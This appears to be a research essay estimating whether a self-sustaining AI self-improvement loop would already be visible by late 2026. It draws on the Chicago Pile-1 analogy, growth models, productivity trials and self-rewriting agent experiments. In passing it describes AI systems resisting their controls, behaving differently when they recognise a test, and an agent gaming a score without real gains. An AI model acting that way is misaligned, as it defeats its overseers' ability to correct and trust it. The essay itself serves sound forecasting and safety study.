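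The physicists had also practiced on thirty smaller experimental piles, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), and Fermi predicted the critical point "almost to the exact brick" days in advance. Well before the pile reached the critical layer, the team inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and took them out once a day to check how close the pile was to going critical.

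On 2 December, Fermi's team drew out the last cadmium rod a little at a time. After each move the neutron count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had said it would. In mid-afternoon he ordered the rod out another foot and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It climbed for 28 minutes, and the pile was producing about half a watt when he had the reaction stopped.

The climb was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come from fragments that break down some time after the atom splits. With all the cadmium out, k was 1.0006, so the pile needed these late neutrons to sustain itself, and Fermi found that its activity doubled about once a minute. If all the neutrons had been released as the atom split, the same k would have doubled the activity every tenth of a second (Yudkowsky, 2013, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*). This delay gave the operators time to act,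 rather than hiding the danger as in the Greenland example, because Fermi knew its size and had instruments that registered the rise from the start.

### The pile as an analogy for takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned of a sudden takeoff, made the pile a standard example in that debate. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he notes that one more layer of bricks or another foot of control rod can make the tiny difference between a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006. If Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56, the result could have been disastrous for Chicago. The failure of earlier layers to start a reaction was no reason to expect the next one to fail.

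Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because a pile repeats the same process, while a self-improving AI cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Its progress would therefore not follow a smooth curve at a rate anyone could calculate. He still thought it made sense to ask for the AI's average multiplication factor, k. His 2013 paper uses the pile to distinguish three outcomes: self-improvement fizzles out if k is below one, growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy if k is slightly above one, and a single AI improves explosively if k is well above one and returns are quick. In a footnote, he says he does not intend this as an argument by analogy.

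The example is a good warning against counting failures, but it does not show a threshold arriving without notice. At a k of 0.9994, each stray neutron already gave rise to a chain of about 1,700. Foil activity had nearly tripled between layers 51 and 54. Nobody who saw those readings would have expected three more layers to make no difference. The pile's long-run behaviour did change abruptly at k = 1, from levelling off to growing without limit, but the two are hard to tell apart at first. With a control rod one centimetre beyond the critical position, activity took about four hours to double. On the day the pile went critical, Fermi kept calculating the rate of rise for several minutes before he announced that the reaction was self-sustaining.

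The size of the steps also affected how much warning the team had. Suppose they had added 21 layers at a time and taken readings only at layers 15 and 36. Foil activity would have risen from 42 to 470, with no sign of a runaway reaction, and the next step would have taken them past the threshold. They could still have known to stop, because a straight line through the two values of R²/A reaches zero at layer 49, but only if they had known to plot R²/A. A new generation of AI models may be a large step or a small one, and there is no accepted equivalent of R²/A to show which.

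One reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* argued that its story about Fermi counts against Yudkowsky's own position. Fermi was right because he had a powerful model that made a precise prediction, the reader said, and in the takeoff debate Yudkowsky's opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, was the one who claimed to have such a model. Another reader replied that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, which is nothing like a tested theory of neutrons. But that reader conceded that Yudkowsky hadn't produced a mathematical model either, so the story showed only that a sudden change was plausible. This seems right. The pile proves that feedback loops can have sharp thresholds, but we can't infer from it whether AI research has one, or at what level.

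Yudkowsky himself stresses that Fermi understood uranium well enough to say which movement of the rod would start the reaction, and that nobody understands the improvement of AI systems to that degree. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same point about the safety margin. The team knew before they started that a k about 0.65% above one would turn a controllable reactor into one that runs away on prompt neutrons. Yudkowsky also observes that uranium bricks do not push the control rod back out, whereas a capable AI might resist its controls. Bricks do not interfere with the foil measurements either, but a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it.

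### What a silent step can teach

How much forecasters can learn from a step that triggers nothing depends on whether the step was new, whether its effects would appear quickly, and whether anyone can measure progress toward the threshold before reaching it.

A step in AI progress can reach a new level on one measure but not on another. If the threshold depends on how much of the research AI does, each of the five months in which that share rose from 1% to 26% at Anthropic was a new test, even if the models themselves had hardly improved.

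Those tests are also very recent. Anthropic reported the 26% share only in August 2026, and if a takeoff that began then had a median delay of one year, there would still be a 79% chance of seeing no sign of it by December.

Measurement could make up for both problems, as it did in Chicago. Suppose people supply a steady flow of improvements and AI multiplies them as the pile multiplied stray neutrons. If AI research ran at twice the pace it would have without AI, the loop gain would be one half. METR's estimate for Anthropic compares the company's pace with that of a year earlier and attributes only part of the increase to AI, so it does not quite measure the speedup over research without AI. It is also a single reading. To extrapolate as Fermi did, forecasters would need the same measurement at several capability levels, and some reason to think the curve between them bends in the safe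 direction.

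## What models of the feedback loop predict before takeoff

Fermi could interpret his foil readings because he had a theory of how a pile behaves below the threshold. Economists and AI researchers have built comparable, though much less reliable, theories of AI research. Most of these theories did not predict a takeoff by now, so its absence is little evidence against them.

### The growth equation

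Most of the models build on a single equation. Let A stand for the capability of AI systems, and suppose that the speed at which A improves depends on how high A already is:

dA/dt = kA^r.

The constant k sets the overall pace, and r describes how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. If r is one, doubling A doubles the speed. If r is two, doubling A quadruples it. Dividing both sides by A^r and integrating from a starting level of A = 1 gives

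A(t) = [1 + (1 − r)kt]^(1/(1 − r)) if r is not one, and A(t) = e^(kt) if r is one.

When r is below one, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly one, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When r is above one, the expression in square brackets falls to zero at t = 1/[(r − 1)k], and A goes to infinity on that date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Some factor missing from the equation must limit growth before that date.

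The time needed to double A is proportional to A^(1 − r), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes twelve months.

| r | First four doublings, in months | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Growth keeps slowing |
| 0.9 | 12, 12.9, 13.8, 14.8 | Growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
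| 1.1 | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 | Infinite after 15 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Infinite after 2 years |

With r at 0.9, the first three doublings take 38.6 months, and with r at 1.1 they take 33.6. The process with r at 1.1 is a takeoff and the other slows down forever, but errors in measuring AI capability could easily hide a difference of five months in three years. A weak takeoff could therefore go unnoticed for years, though one with r at 2 would be impossible to miss.

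### Returns to software research

The growth equation applies once AI does the research. While people do it, economists use a model by Charles Jones, a more general form of the one behind Davidson's research clock:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most one and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, while β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With a fixed staff, the exponent on A is below one and progress slows, so research fields have to keep hiring to maintain their pace.

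Now suppose that AI can do everything a researcher does, and let A measure software efficiency, meaning the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power can produce. The number of AI researchers is then C × A, where C is the computing power available. Putting this in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β),

which is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. It produces a takeoff if λ is greater than β.

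If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, for example, the exponent is 0.5 while a fixed human staff does the research and 1.3 once AI does all of it. Before full automation, each doubling takes 41% longer than the previous one, and afterwards each takes 19% less time. A forecaster who watched only the first phase would see progress slowing, even though the second phase is a takeoff.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, tried to establish whether λ/β is above one. The two exponents are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier. In Jones's model, software efficiency grows at the rate δL^λA^(−β), which stays steady only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. In a period of steady progress, therefore,

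λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input.

Researchers can count how many times efficiency doubles each time research input doubles. Eth and Davidson call this ratio r, the same name as the exponent in the growth equation. The two quantities differ, but both pass 1 at the same point. Eth and Davidson judged that the ratio may well be above 1.

Figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) leave it unclear whether full automation would lead to a takeoff. Better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. Estimates of recent staff growth at leading AI companies range from doubling to tripling each year. If research input doubled each year over the whole period, the ratio is 1.35, which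 implies a takeoff after full automation. If it tripled, the ratio is 0.85, which implies that progress would fizzle out.

Both figures also attribute to researchers progress that they could not have made without more chips. Companies were expanding their computing power while the researchers worked, but after full automation, software could improve much faster than the supply of chips grows.

### Why partial automation can stay quiet

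Long before full automation, AI does some research tasks and people do the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 days. AI learns to do a fraction f of the work instantly, and the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes 100 × (1 − f) days, so

speed-up = 1/(1 − f).

Research is twice as fast when AI does 50% of the work, 10 times as fast when it does 90%, and 100 times as fast when it does 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies the speed by ten, as much as automating the first 90% did.

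When Anthropic's share of research done with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%, the speed-up given by the formula rose only from 1.01 to 1.35. METR estimated a larger increase, with the company's pace doubling in a year. The formula leaves out AI's help with tasks that people still supervise, as well as growth in staff and computing power. But it also overstates the speed-up by assuming that AI works instantly. If AI instead does its share ten times as fast as people would, the speed-up is 5.3 when that share is 90% and 9.2 when it is 99%.

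Whether a speed-up becomes a takeoff depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, each capability level needs 20% more work than the last, and reaching it lets AI do another 10% of the research instantly.

| Share of research done by AI | Months to the next level without AI | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 10% | 14.4 | 13.0 |
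| 20% | 17.3 | 13.8 |
| 30% | 20.7 | 14.5 |
| 40% | 24.9 | 14.9 |
| 50% | 29.9 | 14.9 |
| 60% | 35.8 | 14.3 |
| 70% | 43.0 | 12.9 |
| 80% | 51.6 | 10.3 |
| 90% | 61.9 | 6.2 |

The gaps between levels grow until AI does about half of the research, and then they start to shrink. When AI does 30%, it already saves six months on the next level, but someone looking only at the dates would conclude that progress was stalling. The threshold depends on how much more work each level needs than the last. The gaps would start to shrink after AI's share reached 30% if each level needed 15% more work, and after 80% if each needed 50% more.

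A quiet period of this kind need not last long. GovAI reports that Anthropic's share rose by five percentage points a month up to August. At that rate, it would reach 50% in January 2027, 75% in June and 100% in November. This extrapolation is crude because the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. A simpler forecasting model from February 2026 by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, puts 99% automation of AI R&D at around 2032. Davidson's earlier takeoff model, summarised in the LessWrong discussion of *The AI explosion might never happen*, has a median of 2.9 years between 20% and 100% automation. All three timetables are consistent with no takeoff by December 2026.

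### Computing power, data and training time

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI supplied a million extra researchers and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting for chips.

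How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a company's research effort depends equally on labour and computing power, and AI multiplies the labour by ten. If the two inputs are perfect substitutes, research effort rises 5.5 times. If they substitute moderately well, with effort proportional to the square root of each, it rises 3.2 times. If they substitute poorly, with effort equal to their harmonic mean, it rises 1.8 times, and even unlimited labour could only double it, the same speed-up as from automating half of the work.

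To find out which case is closest to reality, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, compiled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One of their two models implied that labour and computing power substitute easily. The other, which accounts for experiments having to grow with the largest AI models, implied that they hardly substitute at all. Whitfill and Wu could not determine from the data which model was right. Ho and Whitfill (2025) write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts "disagree wildly" about how much progress would accelerate.

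Better algorithms may also help less without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability is proportional to T times the smaller of A and T, where T is the computing power used for training. With T fixed at 100, improving algorithms from A = 50 to A = 100 doubles capability, but improving them further to A = 200 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. In that case, a takeoff driven by software alone would stop early.

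Data could be another limit. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, addresses this in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). The paper considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such limits would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating.

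Training time limits how quickly an improvement can take effect. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months to produce, including three months of training. AI that did everything else instantly would cut the cycle to three months, making it four times as fast. Eth and Davidson considered whether AI could also shorten training by using some of its efficiency gains to train models faster instead of making them better. That would remove the limit on the speed-up while efficiency kept improving, though they expected training time to reach some minimum eventually.

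All of these bottlenecks make the absence of a takeoff likely at the levels already passed. That absence is almost equally likely whether a bottleneck will disappear next year or never.

### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

In the growth equation, any r above one leads to infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If capability instead follows

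dA/dt = A × log A,

the growth rate keeps rising as A rises, so growth is faster than exponential. But A never becomes infinite. It takes the same time to go from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 10,000, and the same again to reach 100 million. For A to become infinite in a finite time, the total time spent on all the gains, which is the integral of 1 divided by the speed of improvement, has to be finite. Here it is infinite, though only just, since raising log A to any power above one would make it finite.

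Ord's second result matters more in practice. AI improves itself in rounds, because somebody has to design a better model, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. He calls the time for one round the generation time. If every round takes six months, five years contains ten rounds. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability is still finite after five years. Capability can only become infinite in a finite time if there are infinitely many rounds, which requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

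The time each round takes also has to shrink quickly enough. If successive rounds take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If they take 12 months, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on, each round is still shorter than the last, but the total time grows without limit and capability never becomes infinite. When the rounds shrink fast enough, capability becomes infinite in a finite time even if the gain per round is fixed, so the length of the rounds matters more than the size of the gains.

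Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. In the path he sketches, human researchers first produce exponential growth. AI then shortens the generations, and the growth rate climbs until they reach their minimum length. After that, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off. If the minimum were three months and each generation doubled capability, capability would rise sixteenfold a year during the faster exponential phase.

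The middle part of this path is a takeoff even though nothing becomes infinite, so the impossibility of infinite growth doesn't count against a takeoff. Before then, Ord's path looks like ordinary exponential progress, so he too would expect no takeoff while people still set the length of each round.

His results also limit what anyone can infer from measurements. Capability can grow at an ever faster rate without becoming infinite. If it grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is always finite. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on its whole future course, so no measurement over a limited range can settle the question. A measurement showing that r is currently above one is still evidence for an explosion, but weaker evidence than the standard equation implies.

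### A loop can pass the threshold before anyone notices

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a reproduction number like that of a virus:

R = χa/σ.

Here, a is the boost that better AI could give to later research, and χ is the fraction of that boost that remains after checking, training and deployment. The denominator, σ, is the rate at which further progress gets harder, and the threshold is again one.

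The formula does not include the overall pace of research. A company can progress very fast with R below one by buying more chips and hiring more people, and a slower company can have R above one. Burtsev therefore regards rapid progress as neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

When R is only just above one, the effect of a small extra gain builds up slowly. Suppose R is 1.2, an improvement takes six months to lead to a better research tool, and the rate at which progress gets harder, multiplied by the pace of progress, is one per year. By Burtsev's formula, the effect would take about five and a half years to double. A faster pace of research would shorten the doubling time, but never below 1.9 years unless the six-month delay also shrank. During that time, nobody could tell from a graph of AI progress that the loop was past its threshold.

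A loop can also fall back below the threshold. In Burtsev's reference case, capability x runs from 0 today to a limit of 1 for the current methods, and σ is 2/(1 − x). If the realised boost, χa, stayed at 5, R would be 2.5 today, 1.25 at x = 0.5 and 0.5 at x = 0.8. R would fall to the threshold of 1 at x = 0.6, and the takeoff would end there unless a new method moved the limit.

Looking at one company at a time can also be misleading. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, plus 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone, but together they have an R of 1.1.

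### A condition that companies could measure

Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three quantities that researchers can in principle measure. A self-sustaining acceleration, which is a takeoff in the sense used here, requires

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on AI capability) > 1.

The first quantity is the ratio that Eth and Davidson estimated. Cunningham and colleagues set it at one because, by the estimates they use, software efficiency and research input have both been tripling each year. For the third quantity, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling training compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume doubling software efficiency does the same.

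There is almost no direct evidence for the second quantity. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by about 15%. Doubling software efficiency would then add 4.5 points, which would roughly double research effort and so double software efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the newer model had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

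They then estimate the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold.

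The loop gain is the product of the three quantities, which is 0.56 if productivity rises fourfold. By the formula for the size of a chain of infection, AI's help would eventually make progress 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast, and the speedup would level off there.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' other assumptions to each figure.

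| Rise in research productivity over 16 ECI points | Loop gain | Long-run speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (survey, low end) | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 2 times (survey, high end) | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's engineers) | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 12 times (threshold) | 1 | No limit |

These figures suggest the loop was not sustaining itself, but small changes to the inputs reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research input still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the engineers' 9% would exceed it. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, without a matching rise in software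 progress, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points would have raised productivity by 19%, and the loop gain at the end of the period would have been 1.13. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

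Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's nine authors, wrote in a METR note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the calibration was "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They listed several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

The paper calls one of these a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that process, the total cost can fall by at most half. While the improvement lasts, the loop gain may exceed one and the data may look like the start of a takeoff. Similarly, AI might get rapidly better at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as optimising code, without getting much better at anything else.

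In another feedback loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to produce better AI. This could sustain an acceleration even if AI did no research. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calibration because building data centres takes longer than changing software.

### Naam's estimate

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the model he uses, which comes from Cunningham and colleagues, the loop sustains itself at a gain of 1, so his estimate implies a present gain of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A gain of g multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − g) in the long run, so AI would make progress roughly 11% to 25% faster.

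Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that returns diminish sharply, and that companies need exponentially growing resources just to keep up their pace. He also argues that OpenAI's own data show that the loop is weak. With the other values that Cunningham and colleagues use, a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 means that AI multiplied research productivity by 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 ECI points. That range overlaps with the METR survey, so Naam's estimate is reasonable for anyone who trusts the survey more than they trust Anthropic's engineers. He shares a framework with people who are much less sceptical, and his conclusion depends on a lower estimate of AI's usefulness or of the returns to research.

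METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests a stronger loop, at least at that company. The gain is 0.5 if AI accounts for the whole doubling and about 0.33 if it accounts for only half of the increase. Neither would sustain a takeoff, but both are well above Naam's range.

The need for a loop 5 to 10 times stronger is also limited reassurance, because a gain that doubled every year would reach one in 2.3 to 3.3 years. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

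### How probable was silence?

The last table gives a rough judgement of how likely it was, under each model, that no takeoff would be visible by December 2026. The judgement for the growth equation is based on the assumptions that the loop started in February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent, and that the first doubling took twelve months.

| Model | What it predicted at the levels already passed | Probability of no visible takeoff |
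|---|---|---|
| Growth equation, r = 2 | Capability doubling every six weeks by now | Close to 0 |
| Growth equation, r = 1.1 | Doublings a few weeks shorter than at first | Close to 1 |
| Eth and Davidson | No software takeoff until AI does nearly all the research | Close to 1 |
| Partial automation | A speed-up of about 1.35 at a 26% share | Close to 1 if each level needs at least 15% more work than the last |
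| *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* | Ordinary exponential growth while people set the length of each round | Close to 1 |
| Burtsev, R just above one | A loop past its threshold, with effects too slow to see | Close to 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | A finite speed-up, of at most about 2.3 | About 0.96 |
| Naam | A speed-up of 1.11 to 1.25 | Close to 1 |

Because the calibration is uncertain, the 0.96 includes a 20% chance that the loop gain passed one in August 2026. If it did, the chance of seeing nothing by December is 0.79, assuming a median delay of one year before the takeoff becomes visible. The overall chance of seeing nothing by December is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.79.

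Only a strong feedback loop that started early would probably have produced a takeoff by now. A forecaster who began with an 80% belief in a takeoff threshold, and put a third of that on a strong early loop, should now be at about 73%. If they had put all of it on the other models, they should still be close to 80%.

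## Experiments on AI systems that do AI research

The loop gains calculated above depend on how much improvements in AI raise research productivity. Randomised trials can measure whether AI makes people faster. Small self-improvement loops can show whether an AI system keeps improving without human help.

### Developers who thought AI had helped

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 programmers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks from their project, and the researchers then used a simulated coin flip to assign each task to allow or forbid AI. Because the programmers listed the tasks first, AI could not influence what counted as a task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours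 on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted that AI would cut it by nearly 40%.

Screen recordings showed that when developers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects very well, including many things the AI could not use because nobody had written them down. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well help in smaller or less familiar projects, and that better models might help even in this setting.

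The finding that the developers misjudged AI's effect has held up better than the finding that AI slowed them down. They predicted how long each task would take fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect. They overestimated their productivity with AI by a factor of 1.19/0.80, or about 1.5. If Anthropic's engineers overestimated theirs by as much, their fourfold gain would be 2.7-fold, and the loop gain calculated from it would fall from 0.56 to 0.40.

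### Developers who would not work without it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut these ten developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown. For the 47 new recruits the estimate is a 4% saving, with an interval from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown.

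METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

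Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time for 40% of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and that all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds from the trial half of the tasks that AI would speed up, only a quarter of the remaining tasks benefit, and the trial underestimates the saving at 12.5%.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and finds effects from 5% to 25% for different tasks and developers. With assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, it estimates 20%. Measurement is also harder when developers work with several AI agents at once, because those who switch to another task while an agent works cannot easily say how long either task took.

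The 2025 slowdown is therefore a finding about tools from early 2025, not about current AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models cause "material acceleration" but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed sets of tasks, and assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. The last design would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

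Neither trial measured AI research itself. If programming takes up half of a researcher's time and AI cuts that half by 18%, the whole job takes only 9% less time. But AI may also help with the other half, or make it worthwhile to run experiments that nobody would have run otherwise, and a trial that times a fixed list of tasks would not measure these benefits.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

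Self-improvement loops remove the developer from the process of improving an AI system. Most of them change only the harness, which is the software that gives the underlying language model its instructions, tools and memory.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a borderline case. It searches for better algorithms, but according to *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), its own search procedure stays fixed. The algorithms it finds therefore don't make it better at finding more unless people use them to build a better system.

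*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own harness. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help, but it tests each change on a benchmark instead. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) applies a similar method to an agent that does AI research, in a system called AIDE². *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu et al., 2026) describes a system called MASS, which also retrains the model.

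| System | What changed | What stayed fixed | Length of run | Score at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The model, and the rules for choosing which agent to modify next | 80 rounds, two weeks, about $22,000 | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | The models, and the agent that did the rewriting | 99 proposed rewrites, eight days | 0.703 to 0.778 on AI research tasks |
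| MASS | The model, and its instructions for organising a team of copies | The harness | Two cycles of retraining | About 29% to 32% on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks |

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 20% to 50%, but not all of that gain came from self-improvement. In a control run, the original agent made all the modifications, and the score still reached 39%, though the gains tapered off quickly. Ordinary search could therefore produce 19 of the 30 points, and at most the other 11 came from improved agents making better improvements. The full run also cost more than twice as much as the control, so extra spending may account for some of the 11.

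The full system also keeps an archive of old agents and sometimes returns to one that scored poorly. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent could modify only the latest version, the score reached just 23%. They left open whether the full system would have kept improving after 80 rounds.

Later projects leave less of the system fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with the results of an agent's whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), hyperagents can also edit the procedure that proposes the changes.

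### Does a better agent make better improvements?

AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 proposed rewrites, the last of them at step 85. Srikanth and colleagues, who work at the company Weco AI, call this a sustained trend. But the best score so far can only go up, so some new records are bound to appear. Imagine that all 100 agents, including the original, were random draws from the same pool and none built on another. The second would beat the first with probability 1/2, the third would be the best so far with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of new records is

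1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 4.2.

The main run produced seven accepted rewrites, and two repeat runs produced two and four, an average of 4.3 across the three. These counts are therefore no evidence that the improvements built on one another.

There is better evidence that the final agent was a real improvement. On programming-contest problems that played no part in the selection, it scored 1,790, compared with 1,536 for the original and 1,511 for Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years. It also cheated less on a separate set of programming tasks, where the share of cases in which the agent raised its measured score without a matching real gain fell from 55% to 32%.

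For a takeoff, a better agent must also be better at producing the next one. In the main run, Weco's production agent did all the rewriting, so Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call an ignition test. They had the best agent from the first 50 steps run the loop three times, for 50 steps each, and had the production agent do the same from the same starting point.

The self-improved agent's runs ended at an average score of 0.780 and the production agent's at 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and more would have been too expensive. The main run ended at 0.778, so the loop may have been levelling off near 0.78 for these models and tasks, whichever agent was used.

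### Retraining the model as well

MASS starts with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The model plans how copies of itself should divide up a research task, does the work, judges the results and revises the plan. Lee and colleagues then train the model on the attempts it judged best, and the new model takes over the planning, research and judging.

Two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compared the results on three new research tasks. Excluding ties, the first retrained model beat the original in 53.9% of comparisons, and the second beat the first in 60.8%, so the second gain was larger.

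A takeoff would produce that pattern, but two cycles and three tasks are very little evidence. Other measures did not show the same pattern. The model's agreement with the stronger judges rose from 73% to 91% in the first cycle and only to 93% in the second. Its score on Terminal-Bench, which tests practical computer work, fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, a drop small enough to be noise. The model had improved mainly at work that resembled its training tasks.

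MASS provides some evidence on the question the ignition test left open. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out two sets of plans, its own and those of the first retrained model. The retrained model's plans won 64% of the comparisons. Since the same model carried out both sets, the difference must come from better planning. However, the retrained model had trained on most of the 12 tasks, so its advantage on new tasks could be smaller.

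In the experiments, using GPT-5.5 only to judge the results helped less than using it both to judge them and to revise the plans. This suggests that the loop is limited by the difficulty of thinking of better plans, which seems to be harder than recognising them at this model strength.

### What it means when a loop levels off

According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly. Several of the reasons have little to do with takeoff, which would weaken an argument from these loops that AI research as a whole will level off too.

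*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) proves that if quality has a fixed maximum, the gains from repeated revision must eventually shrink towards zero. For example, an agent that starts at 20% on a benchmark can gain a point per round for at most 80 rounds. A percentage score would level off with or without a takeoff, so the levelling off alone has a likelihood ratio of one.

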